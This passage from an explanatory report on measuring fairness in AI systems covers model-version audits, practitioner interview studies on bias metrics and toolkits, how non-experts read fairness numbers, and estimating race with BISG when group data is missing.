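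Each response would also need to identify the exact model version that produced it. Providers already return a model name, but the name returned for claude-fable-5-1 was the same before and after its results changed, so a useful record would also have to cover the settings and filters. Companies need to keep their own records too, including the full prompt and the scoring rules. Facchini could rule out a prompt change for gpt-4.1 only because the 2025 prompts were still on file.

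The other proposal is to audit a class of models, such as a provider's successive versions or the leading models from several providers. If they all share a bias, that finding is likely to hold even after any one of them is replaced. In this study, an auditor who had tested all four models in 2025 could have correctly warned a fund that the models' successors would also favor elite founders.

But the auditor could not have told the fund how strong the preference would be, because it ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 in the runs with the original startup description. A company can therefore use a class audit to learn which biases to look for, but applying a rule with a numerical limit, such as the four-fifths rule, still requires testing the model in use. The class can also have exceptions, as gpt-5.6-sol showed no elite preference when the startup was in climate technology.

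A company can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model, one whose weights can be downloaded, on its own computers. The model then changes only when the company changes it, so the company can keep using the version that was audited. It still has to repeat the audit if it changes the prompt or uses the model for a different decision.

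## What do practitioners need from a metric, and why do they set published ones aside?

Researchers have published many free tests for bias in language models, but people who evaluate commercial systems often write their own. To find out why, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners for an hour each between June and August 2024. Six worked at large technology companies, three at AI startups, two at large companies in other industries and one at a nonprofit. The practitioners checked systems such as chatbots and search engines for representational harms, which means stereotyping a social group, demeaning it or leaving it out.

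All 12 had rejected at least one public test or tool, and five had found none they could use. No more than two of them used any one test or tool.

### Seven requirements

Harvey and colleagues drew up seven requirements from their own experience and a literature review, then asked about each one. The examples here apply these requirements to a company that screens job applications with a language model.

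| Requirement | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The test measures what people think it measures | A test of gender bias consists of sentences that merely mention men or women |
| Reliability | Similar uses give similar results, especially over time | The same model and prompt show a gap of 3 points on Monday and 9 on Friday |
| Specificity | The test fits the system, its use and its setting | The test covers casual conversation, but the product ranks résumés |
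| Extensibility | People can adapt the test to other systems and uses | A Polish employer can't replace the American names |
| Scalability | The test can cope with a growing workload | Each applicant requires 25 extra requests to the model |
| Interpretability | The people who rely on the result can understand it | The test gives 0.3, and nobody knows whether that is bad |
| Actionability | People can act on the result | The score gets worse, but nobody can tell what to fix |

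The validity example resembles a real case in which one participant opened a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many of its samples just contained gendered keywords. Another participant said that every public benchmark their team used had a few rows that made no sense, which led the team to question each benchmark as a whole.

Everyone considered validity and specificity, and nobody used a test they thought lacked either. They usually thought about interpretability and actionability only after a test had passed those checks. Scalability seldom determined their choice, although two people who wanted to check live systems had sometimes rejected tests because of delays or usage limits. Nobody mentioned extensibility as a reason for choosing a test.

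Reliability hardly affected participants' choices. They said that it concerned them, but none reported rejecting a test because its results were unstable. Harvey and colleagues suggest that so many tests failed on validity or specificity that practitioners never got as far as checking reliability. A simpler reason may also be that unstable results show up only if someone runs the test several times, whereas anyone can spot a mislabeled question by reading it. The interviews can't separate these explanations. In either case, a company that writes its own test still has the problem, because its results can also change with the seed, the prompt or the sample.

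Participants named no requirements beyond these seven, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the interviewers had asked about these seven. Participants also raised obstacles unrelated to a test's quality. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier paper on the interviews, reports how many people mentioned each. Six were uncomfortable with public benchmarks because a model might have seen the questions in training. Three mentioned data licenses or security, and two had no time to look for existing tests. One described pressure to build new tests so that the company could claim capabilities of its own.

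### Choosing a metric and the groups to compare

A team that wants to measure fairness may still not agree on what to measure. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed product managers, then led two workshops with each of seven teams to plan a test that reports performance by demographic group.

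Some teams could calculate a standard metric for each group, such as the share of words a speech recognizer gets wrong, but most had no such metric. A team that made text prediction software usually counted how often people accepted its suggestions. One member objected that "usage is not a success metric". For example, someone who finds typing difficult might accept a mediocre suggestion to save effort, so equal acceptance rates across groups wouldn't prove that the suggestions were equally good. The team invented metrics for the quality of suggestions and the severity of the worst failures.

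A team working on fraud detection for money-transfer companies had a deeper disagreement. The people responsible for catching fraud wanted the strictest possible model, while the business side didn't want to treat almost every client as a suspect. A team member said the argument "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team eventually "gave in to the commercial point of view", and its manager explained that "the customer defines what is the best metric". The customer here was the transfer company, and nobody had consulted the people whose transfers the system might wrongly flag.

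The teams also identified many more groups than they could test. They considered ranking the groups by severity of harm, ease of collecting data, ease of fixing the problem, risk of bad publicity and importance of the market. One team discussed British English speakers because it could help them quickly, although its product probably served other groups worse.

A participant suggested multiplying the harm by the share of users affected. Suppose a team rates one problem 2 out of 10 for severity and another 10 out of 10. The first affects 30% of users and the second 3%:

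2 × 0.30 = 0.6

10 × 0.03 = 0.3

The team would fix the milder problem first, although the other problem harms each person it affects five times as much. Madaio and colleagues warn that this kind of calculation favors large groups over small ones that may be more marginalized.

Teams without demographic data on their users considered asking their colleagues for data instead. One participant pointed out that this would cover only people who type and talk like the people building the system.

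### Fairness toolkits in use

Fairness toolkits are meant to save practitioners from writing their own metrics. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched 11 practitioners try Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, which offers more than 70 bias metrics, for the first time. All 11 had dealt with fairness problems at work. Their task was to build a model to help schools decide which students needed tutoring, using about 650 records from Portuguese secondary schools.

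Seven participants started by predicting grades as numbers. Five of them switched to sorting cases into categories when they found that the toolkits gave more support for it. Only two of the 11 objected to letting the software influence their choice of task.

The change can hide unfairness. Suppose a model predicts grades two points too low for every student in group B and correctly for everyone in group A. If students with predicted grades below 10 receive tutoring, the model makes the wrong decision only for students in B who will get between 10 and 12. If there are no such students, the equalized odds difference is 0. But a school that used the predicted grades to place students in advanced classes would underestimate everyone in group B.

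The toolkits also didn't prevent a common mistake. Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered that other columns might carry the same information.

The one-hour session may have encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would work the same way in their jobs. In an online survey by the same researchers, 14 of 24 people said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Speed also matters in choosing a toolkit. Ten of the 11 interviewees said a toolkit had to fit easily into their existing work, and eight noted that Fairlearn resembles scikit-learn, a programming library many of them already used.

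Deng and colleagues suggest adding warnings about common mistakes where people are likely to make them. They acknowledge that if toolkits are easier to use, people may use them carelessly. Several participants also wanted charts they could show to managers, which raises the separate question of what people without technical training understand.

### Homemade metrics, stand-ins and no metrics

Teams that build recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products people see, have particular trouble with published metrics. For *Fairness Practices in Industry*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers and researchers on such teams at seven large technology companies over three weeks in 2022. The interviewees typically wrote more than five new metrics for each project, and one said most of their team's metrics were "intuition-based".

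Practitioners had practical reasons for setting published metrics aside. A recommender has to treat both viewers and creators fairly, while many published metrics assume one set of people and only a few groups. One participant had thousands of groups to consider, many with very little data. Lum, Zhang and Bower's work on small groups implies that, in this situation, the gap between the highest and lowest groups would be large by chance alone.

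But homemade metrics are hard to reuse even within one company. About half of the participants had trouble reusing metrics that colleagues had written. They could find the code, but they often couldn't find an explanation of what the metric was for or when it applied.

Many teams don't measure fairness at all. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners whose projects covered 23 countries. Three used explicit fairness metrics, 11 used ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy, as a stand-in, and 12 did little or no evaluation of fairness. Another table in the paper divides the same people into groups of 16 and eight, so the split between stand-ins and little or no evaluation is uncertain. On either count, hardly anyone measured fairness directly.

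One participant said of a model trained on COVID-19 data that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". Suppose a model is right for 720 of 800 people in group A and 80 of 200 in group B. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but it is right for 90% of group A and only 40% of group B. A team can find this gap by calculating the accuracy measure it already uses separately for each group.

Some of these participants may have had less reason to measure fairness between people. Their fields included wireless communication and remote sensing, and one participant's fairness requirement was to predict traffic equally well on all types of road. Several had also been working for only a year or two. The figures therefore don't show how often teams skip fairness tests on systems that make decisions about loans or jobs.

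### Why fairness work loses out

Sixteen of the 26 participants told Boufaied and colleagues that fairness played no part when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines. Some clients never asked for it. One participant said their project had no fairness requirement, "so there wasn't a trade off". Another, who managed a data science team and used fairness metrics, said fairness would lose priority unless it was an explicit product requirement.

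Practitioners have little time for fairness work, even at companies with specialist fairness teams. Of the 11 recommender practitioners, nine spent about 5% of their work time on reducing bias, and the other two spent up to 10%. When Yan and colleagues asked whether this was enough, only two said they should spend much more. One explained that work on the metrics the company considered important had more impact.

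Responsibility is often unclear as well. In the survey by Deng and colleagues, only five of 31 respondents said their organization had a defined process for fairness. Fifteen said it had none, and 11 didn't know. Most of the recommender practitioners could decide for themselves whether to act on the fairness team's advice. They took turns being on call for system failures but didn't treat unfairness as that kind of emergency.

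The recommender teams found their lawyers easier to work with than the fairness team. If the legal team refused a request for data, one participant said, "it is a clear No", and the recommender team knew why. Advice from the fairness team could contain unfamiliar terms, refer to an outdated design or describe a problem that nobody knew how to solve. Clearer writing alone may not fix this, because a rule such as "do not collect race" is much easier to state and follow than "treat creators fairly".

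Practitioners also tend not to measure harms they can't fix. Several told Harvey and colleagues that they gave such measurements low priority because their time was limited and the results probably wouldn't be useful. This makes sense for one team with a deadline, but if every team does it, there will be the least evidence about the harms that are hardest to fix.

Several teams told Madaio and colleagues that managers wanted proof of unequal performance before they would fund a test, but the teams needed the test to get that proof. A small trial on one product and a few groups could provide the evidence needed to get a larger test funded.

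### How common are these problems?

These five research teams interviewed or held workshops with at most 93 people, and none of the teams chose participants at random. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview. Many people declined because of confidentiality agreements. The researchers expect participants were more likely than others to have struggled with public tests, and say their results can't show how common the problems are.

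Even a random sample of this size would give an imprecise estimate. If three of 26 randomly chosen practitioners used explicit fairness metrics, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all practitioners who use them would run from about 2% to 30%. That interval doesn't account for bias from interviewing volunteers.

Interviews are better at identifying problems than at counting them. Harvey and colleagues stopped when several interviews in a row had revealed no new challenges, which suggests they had found most of the problems that people like their participants would mention. In the study by Boufaied and colleagues, the 26th and last participant still raised a new challenge, about AI-generated images in training data, so their list is probably incomplete.

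The research teams recruited differently, which makes their agreement more convincing. Madaio and colleagues advertised partly on message boards about fairness, which probably attracted people who cared about it more than most. Boufaied and colleagues left fairness out of their invitations to avoid this, and still heard about deadlines and client demands. The studies aren't completely independent, however, because Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research co-wrote both the Harvey and the Madaio papers.

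The evidence therefore shows that these barriers exist in several kinds of company, but not that most companies face all of them. It is also mainly about fairness. Some participants reported similar problems with tests of disinformation and machine translation, but none of the studies were designed to examine robustness metrics. The toolkit and recommender interviews date from 2022 or earlier, so details about particular software may be outdated.

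### Separating the policy question from the measurement

Separating what a system should do from whether it does it can make responsibilities clearer. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook, now Meta, did this for its own large systems. The team treated how to balance different people's interests as a question of product and policy design, and used measurement to check whether the system achieved the chosen balance. It separately measured how its models and the people who label content treated different groups.

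The same separation could work for the money-transfer company in this invented example:

1. Managers decide how many legitimate transfers the company may wrongly flag in order to catch fraud, and set a limit of 3% for every group. They record who made the decision and why.
2. Specialists carefully re-examine a random sample of transfers from each group.
3. Evaluators compare the specialists' findings with the labels that ordinary reviewers gave the same transfers.
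4. They compare the specialists' findings with the model's decisions.
5. If any group is above the limit, managers decide whether to change the model, the reviewers' instructions or the limit.

Suppose the evaluators find these results:

| Share of legitimate transfers wrongly flagged | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| By reviewers | 2% | 5% |
| By the model | 2% | 5% |

If the model learned to copy the reviewers, a test against their labels would miss the gap, much as cost data failed to show unmet medical need. Comparing the model and the reviewers with the specialists reveals the gap and suggests that it began with the reviewers, so retraining the model on the same labels wouldn't help. The specialists can be biased too, but the company can at least have two of them examine each case independently.

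Madaio and colleagues doubt that a company can separate the two questions neatly. They quote Bakalar and colleagues and reply that an organization's priorities affect every part of fairness work, including how people label data. The fraud detection team's dispute over a metric supports their point, since it was really about whose interests should come first.

The separation is still useful if the company treats the choice of metric as part of the policy decision. An evaluator then has a written limit to test against, and a manager is accountable for it. But this doesn't ensure that the limit is fair to the people whose transfers the company flags, especially if nobody consults them.

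### In-house tests and shared ones

A company that writes its own test can match it closely to the product. One participant told Harvey and colleagues that their team needed workplace scenarios because public tests covered conversations outside work. A company can also keep its questions private, which makes it less likely that a model has already seen them, and it can use customer data that it isn't allowed to share.

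The cost is that nobody can compare the results with another company's. Suppose two companies use the same model, which gives a biased answer to 2% of easy questions and 12% of hard ones. Company X's test is 70% easy questions and company Y's is 30%:

X: 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%

Y: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 12% = 9%

Company Y's model appears much more biased, although the only difference is the mix of questions. Outsiders who can't see the tests can't discover this.

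An in-house test can also fit the product and still miss important harms. A participant in the workshops run by Madaio and colleagues said that the problems the team found depended largely on its members' perspectives. A team with no speakers of a dialect may not think to test it.

Small in-house tests have a statistical weakness too. One participant in the study by Harvey and colleagues worked at a company that preferred a short list of perhaps 30 cases that must never fail, as in ordinary software testing. Such a list is good for catching the return of a known fault. But a model that fails 5% of similar cases would still pass all 30 about one time in five:

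0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

Harvey and colleagues recommend shared tests that companies can adapt. The designers would first define exactly what they want to measure, for example by deciding whether "stereotype" includes flattering ones. They would then publish the test in separate parts that users can change, along with evidence of its validity and reliability. They would also publish typical scores, so that a company that scores 0.3 could see whether that is unusual.

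A shared résumé test might have separate parts for names, work histories, instructions to the model, and scoring. The Polish employer could replace the names and work histories but keep the scoring. It would then have to recheck the test, because the new names might suggest social class as well as gender. Harvey and colleagues accept that a test that closely fits one setting is usually harder to adapt to others.

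A company can keep its results partly comparable with other companies' by running part of the shared test unchanged alongside its own version. In the earlier example, if companies X and Y both ran the same 500 questions, they would get similar results on those and see that their models were equally biased. Each could still use its private questions to decide whether its product was ready. The shared questions would need replacing from time to time, because developers might train models on them.

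Other proposals focus on the organization. Yan and colleagues recommend a standard template for documenting fairness metrics and earlier involvement of fairness teams, which would help with the problems of reuse and outdated advice. Boufaied and colleagues recommend training, which could correct the belief that an accurate model must be fair but wouldn't give anyone more time or make a client ask for fairness. Some workshop participants wanted a company-wide list of groups to test. Madaio and colleagues doubt that such a list would reflect the needs of marginalized people if the same business priorities determined its contents.

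None of the five studies tested whether its recommendations work. The workshops provide a little evidence that proposals that depend on spare time may fail. The researchers encouraged each of the seven teams to continue planning its fairness test before the second session, two to six weeks later, but none had discussed it again by then.

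## Can people without technical training understand these numbers?

Many of the people who act on a fairness or robustness metric have no training in machine learning or statistics. At the lender, they might include:

| Reader | Decision | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Whether to release the model | Whether any gap exceeds the company's limit, and whether the current process does better |
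| Lawyer | Whether the company could defend the result | Which groups are worse off, and whether chance could explain the gap |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate | How the gap compares with those at other lenders |
| Loan officer | When to question a recommendation | Which mistakes the model makes most often, and for whom |
| Applicant | Whether to challenge a refusal | How often the model refuses people who would repay |

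Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, argue that engineers often miss the questions decision-makers have. An engineer may hand over a chart believing it explains the model, when the decision-maker wants to know whether the data can be trusted in all conditions. This is an opinion based partly on practical experience. Other researchers have tested what non-specialists understand.

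### Everyday versions of fairness metrics

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) rewrote fairness metrics as rules for a manager to follow. Under demographic parity, for example, women's share of job offers had to equal their share of applicants. Participants answered nine questions about the rule. One question was whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. The correct answer is no, because the most qualified applicants might all be men.

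The first survey covered only demographic parity. Its 147 participants answered an average of 6.2 of the nine questions correctly. Random guessing would have produced about four correct answers, since seven questions had two options and the other two had four.

The second survey randomly gave each of 349 people one of four hiring rules:

| Metric | Rule in everyday words | Score compared with demographic parity |
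|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Women make up the same share of offers as of applicants | – |
| Equal false positive rates | Unqualified men and women are equally likely to get an offer | 5 points lower |
| Equalized odds | The rules above and below both apply | 8 points lower |
| Equal false negative rates | Qualified men and women are equally likely to be turned down | 11 points lower |

Only the 11-point difference met the study's standard for statistical significance. The average score was 53%, and guessing would have earned about 40%. Saha and colleagues dropped questions that didn't fit with the rest, and these differed for each rule, so the comparison between rules is rough.

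Several people who saw the hardest rule couldn't understand why a manager would turn down qualified applicants at all. A more natural wording is that qualified men and women should be equally likely to get an offer. This means the same thing, because anyone who isn't turned down gets an offer. The survey didn't test this wording, but a company could use it at no extra cost.

People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. Half of the participants said they relied at least partly on their own ideas of fairness instead of the rule, and those who mixed the two scored lower than those who used only the rule.

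People who understood a rule better also tended to dislike it more. In the first survey, people who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. Saha and colleagues worry that people who understand a metric least may also be least likely to protest. The second survey gives little support to this worry, because the correlation was only 0.11, which explains about 1% of the variation.

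### Labels and charts

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, studied how people read the table of correct and incorrect decisions behind most fairness metrics. They first showed 102 people a standard version, using COMPAS data, with headings such as "false positive". Of these people, 98% had trouble with the terms.

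They then randomly gave 483 other people one of five displays and asked 11 questions:

| Display | Average correct answers (of 11) | How easy it felt (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Table with technical terms | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Table with plain labels, such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended" | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.9 | 4.8 |

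Changing the labels made the biggest difference. The flow chart did slightly better than the relabeled table, but people didn't find it easier, and its advantage wouldn't be statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing three charts.

Plain labels mainly helped people find a number in the table. They made no clear difference on the four questions that asked people to compare groups or work out percentages. Two of those questions are especially easy to confuse:

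- Among people who did not reoffend, what percentage did the tool label high-risk?
- Among people the tool labeled high-risk, what percentage did not reoffend?

The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe centered on two figures, the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. A reader who can't tell them apart will think one side must have made a mistake.

*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) used the flow chart and bar chart together and reported that showing the total for each outcome and each prediction was very helpful when comparing two models.

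### Spotting a problem without understanding the metric

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a dashboard called FairAware on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard shows how fairly a system suggests job vacancies to different groups.

Participants had to choose the meaning of an impact ratio of 0.75 from a list. The right answer was that the disadvantaged group gets the suggestion at 75% of the other group's rate. One of the wrong answers was that there is a 75% chance of getting it. Before the main tasks, 40 of the 70 people chose correctly, and afterward 43 did. But of the 40 who chose correctly at first, 16 scored zero when they had to explain the ratio in their own words, even though they could still see the list of answers.

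Even so, 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that was worst off. Of the rest, 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "women", and only four named the wrong group. People who understood the metrics better were no more likely to succeed, but people who spent longer on the task were more likely to. The dashboard uses colors and scores to show which groups do worst, so people can find a problem without knowing what the numbers mean. They would need to know more to choose between two metrics or judge whether a gap is acceptable.

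People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. Their ratings of how well they understood the dashboard correlated at 0.51 with how familiar they already felt with fairness metrics, but at only 0.26 with their test scores. In the first survey by Saha and colleagues, confidence correlated with scores at 0.39, and in the second there was no relationship. A company that wants to know whether its managers understand a metric should therefore ask them a question about it, such as whether the impact ratio would rise or fall if fewer people in group B got loans. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short questions like this into fairness software.

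Specialists can also misstate what these numbers mean. The FairAware paper's discussion says that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, but by the paper's own definition it indicates fairness.

### A single score or a full table?

FairAware also combines four metrics into one score out of 100%, and users can give some metrics more weight. A single score is simple but easy to misread. One person in an early interview wondered whether 77% meant that 77 out of 100 people were treated fairly. The score also depends heavily on the weights. In an example from the study's questionnaire, the same four results produce a score of 91% with one set of weights and 74% with another.

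Adding detail improves accuracy, but people may not use it. The dashboard had a page for investigating possible causes of a disparity. Only ten of the 70 participants used it for its intended task, including two of the seven who called it the most helpful page. Twenty-two participants said they felt overwhelmed.

A common compromise is to put a simple summary first and let readers open the details. FairAware does this, but the typical participant scored only 43% on the final test of understanding. The test was new and deliberately hard, and participants had used the dashboard for only about 17 minutes, so regular users might do better. The summary still has to make sense on its own, because many people will read nothing else.

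### One result written four ways

Suppose the lender tests a new model on past applicants, 1,000 from group A and 500 from group B, and knows who would have repaid. The equalized odds difference is 0.08. The same result can also be written as rates or as counts:

| Statement | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| The equalized odds difference is 0.08. | The size of the largest gap | Which group is worse off, and what kind of mistake is involved |
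| The model approves 85% of people in A who would repay and 77% in B. It approves 15% of people in A who would default and 12% in B. | The group and the kind of mistake | How many people the mistakes affect |
| Of every 1,000 applicants, the model refuses 90 in A who would repay and 92 in B. | How common these refusals are among all applicants | The gap between people who would repay |
| Of every 1,000 applicants who would repay, the model refuses 150 in A and 230 in B. | The gap, without percentages | How many applicants would repay, and how many bad loans the model approves |

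The third statement makes the groups look almost equal because fewer people in group B would repay (40%, against 60% in group A). The metric Amsterdam chose for its welfare model had the same weakness. Counts are clearer than rates only if the reader knows which people the total includes.

An equalized odds difference of 0.08 could also describe very different models. One might wrongly refuse 2% of qualified applicants in group A and 10% in group B, making the mistake five times as likely for group B. Another might wrongly refuse 50% and 58%, making it about 1.2 times as likely.

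None of the four statements includes the selection rates, which are 57% for A and 38% for B. These rates give an impact ratio of 0.67, so the model fails the four-fifths rule even though its equalized odds difference is below the common limit of 0.1.

### Comparisons and action levels

Even when a number is clearly worded, a manager still has to work out what to do about it. One practitioner interviewed by Harvey and colleagues complained that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem.

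It helps to compare the 8-point gap with the alternatives. The new model is an improvement if the lender's old model had a gap of 15 points, but it would widen the gap if loan officers working alone had a gap of 3. The manager also needs to know how much of the gap could be due to chance. With 600 people who would repay in group A and 200 in group B, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from about 1.5 to 14.5 points.

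An action level is a value at which the company has agreed to do something. The lender could put all of this in a short statement:

"Of every 100 applicants who would repay, the model refuses 15 in group A and 23 in group B. The gap of 8 is above our limit of 5, so we will not release the model yet. The old model's gap was 15. Because the test was small, the new model's true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 15."

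As with the choice of metric, the company has to set the limit before it sees the result. It also needs a rule for uncertain results like this one, where the true gap could be on either side of the limit. For example, the rule could be to delay the release until the company has tested more people from group B.

Writers can restate robustness figures in the same way. "19.7% accuracy on pixelated images" becomes "the model identifies about 197 of every 1,000 pixelated images correctly, compared with 759 of every 1,000 clear ones". The experiments described here tested how well people read fairness metrics and tables of errors, but not robustness figures or confidence intervals. People can misread such figures, as the news report on the Epic sepsis model's AUC showed.

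The advice on presenting metrics rests on evidence of very different strength:

| Advice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Replace technical terms with words from the situation | An experiment that found a clear improvement |
| Use a flow chart | The same experiment, but the improvement was small and could be chance |
| Test readers instead of asking whether they understand | Surveys in which confidence was an unreliable guide; whether testing leads to better decisions is unknown |
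| Write rates as counts per 100 or per 1,000 | Opinion; none of these experiments compared the two |
| Add a comparison and an action level | Opinion, supported by practitioners' complaints |

### Should the people affected choose the metric?

Choosing a fairness metric means deciding which kind of unequal treatment matters most. Technical training doesn't settle that question, which is the main argument for involving the people a system affects. A team led from the University of Glasgow has studied how this might work, using a model that rates people's credit as good or bad.

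For *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) recruited 18 people with no background in AI. Each spent an hour with software that explained eight metrics, then ranked their three favorites and set limits on unfairness. Nobody put demographic parity first, although it is one of the metrics specialists use most. The most popular choices were:

- Conditional statistical parity (seven people), which compares approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having similar savings
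- Counterfactual fairness (six), which checks whether the decision would change if only a person's recorded gender, age or foreign worker status were different
- Consistency (five), which checks whether similar people get the same decision

Two people ranked the last two equally, so they count toward both.

These preferences are useful to a company because they suggest that many applicants want to know whether the model treats them like other people in their position. But the popular metrics can miss serious problems. A model that does not use gender as an input will pass the counterfactual test for gender, even if it disadvantages women through another characteristic, such as part-time work. Conditional statistical parity can hide a disparity if the condition is linked to group membership. One participant pointed out, for example, that age can affect credit history and employment.

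The participants' average limit for a gap between groups was 9.3 points, close to the commonly used 10. Nine chose less than 10, five chose exactly 10 and four chose more, with answers ranging from 0 to 30. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that their limits were stricter than the law and common practice.

The participants then met in three teams to agree on a metric. One team voted. In another, everyone explained their choice and nobody changed their mind, and in the third, a few people dominated the debate. All three eventually combined conditional statistical parity, a group metric, with at least one individual-level metric, but they disagreed about which should come first. One member suggested using the group metric by default and the individual one when somebody complains. A company could follow that procedure, but it would still have to decide what to do when the two metrics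 conflict.

People may also want something that no standard metric measures. In *I think this is fair*, a study by Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), participants considered many characteristics that the law doesn't protect, and some preferred to design their own metrics. Four of the 30 people recruited were left out of the analysis because they judged fairness by what information the model used, not by its results.

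Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, helped 18 people turn their own ideas into fairness metrics. One person's metric was how often the model gives a good rating to foreign workers who had paid late in the past but were good credit risks. When the software couldn't calculate an idea, a researcher wrote the code during the session. Metrics this specific can be unreliable because the test data covered only about 200 people, few of whom may meet all the conditions.

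These studies show that people without technical training can express detailed views about fairness with an hour or two and a researcher's help. They don't show what the public as a whole would choose, because the samples were small, the decisions had no real consequences, and 29 of the 30 people recruited for the 2025 study had a degree. None of the three studies included a later follow-up with the same people, so it is also unclear whether a company that repeated the exercise would get the same metric.

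The strongest objection is that people may choose a metric they have misunderstood. Verheyden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the opinions of people who pass a comprehension test. But Saha and colleagues found that people with less education scored lower, so this would reduce the influence of people who may be most exposed to unfair decisions. A company could instead use the test to find explanations that need rewriting. It could also ask people questions that require no knowledge of metrics, such as whether it is worse to refuse someone who would repay or to lend to someone who will fall into debt. Specialists could then propose a metric that fits the answers and use a few example applicants to show which decisions would be unfair under it.

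## How can a gap between groups be measured when group membership is not recorded?

The lender in the earlier examples knows each applicant's group, but many real lenders don't. US companies that offer credit cards or car loans generally may not require applicants to state their race, yet they must show that they don't discriminate by race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes this conflict and analyzes the errors that result when evaluators estimate race instead.

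### Why the data is missing

Group membership can be missing even when the law allows an organization to ask for it. A US lender may ask applicants their race to check its own compliance, but they can decline to answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn surveys its US members about race and ethnicity and has answers from about 6% of them. Race was also missing for about 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data.

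Many products work without knowing users' group membership, so nobody designed them to collect it. A company may also decide that storing it is too risky, because a leak could expose users to discrimination.

In the European Union, race, disability and other health information belong to "special categories" of personal data, which organizations may process only under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not in these categories, so they are usually easier to obtain.

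### Asking users, or asking someone who already knows

The most direct solution is to ask people which group they belong to, explain why, and keep the answers from whoever makes the decisions. The main danger is that people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the lender's true selection rates are 57% for group A and 43% for group B, and it surveys applicants after telling them the decision. In group A, approved and refused applicants are equally likely to answer. In group B, 20% of approved applicants answer but only 10% of refused ones do. Of 1,000 applicants in B, the lender hears from 86 of the 430 it approved and 57 of the 570 it refused, so B's selection rate appears to be 60%, higher than A's. Asking before the decision would remove this distortion, but people who answer could still differ from those who don't in other ways.

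LinkedIn tried to use statistics to correct for who had chosen to answer its survey. Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected results got the direction of a gap right, but that its size was hard to calibrate. The company would also have needed a new correction for every system it tested.

A trusted third party, such as a statistics agency, may already hold the missing information. The lender could then measure the gap without learning anyone's group:

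1. The lender replaces each applicant's name with a code that the agency can also produce, and sends the codes with its decisions.
2. The agency matches the codes to its own records and finds each person's group.
3. The agency returns only the number of approvals and refusals in each group.

Totals can still reveal an individual's group. If the lender asks about 500 applicants and then about 499 of the same people, the difference between the totals reveals the group of the person left out. The agency therefore has to refuse requests about small groups, limit repeated requests or add random noise to its answers. The results also exclude people whose records don't match, who may not be typical.

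### Estimating race from a name and address

When nobody can supply the data, US evaluators often turn to Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on surnames with census figures on where people live:

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) / the sum of this product over all groups

Suppose 50% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black. An applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to 1 in every 100,000 White Americans and 5 in every 100,000 Black Americans.

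| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Members of the group who live in this area, per 100,000 nationally | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Product | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| Probability for this applicant | 19% | 74% | 7% |

Based on the surname alone, the applicant is probably White, but the address makes it much more likely that the applicant is Black. The calculation assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each group. If Black people with this surname tend to live in different areas from other Black people, the 74% estimate is wrong. BISG also can't estimate disability, and it relies on broad census categories.

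US regulators have used BISG in enforcement, including to support a $98 million fine against a major car lender. The fine was controversial, partly because other studies had found that such estimates exaggerated disparities.

### Cutoffs, weights and bounds

Chen and colleagues traced the exaggeration to evaluators' usual method of assigning each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeded a cutoff, such as 50% or 80%, and leaving out everyone else.

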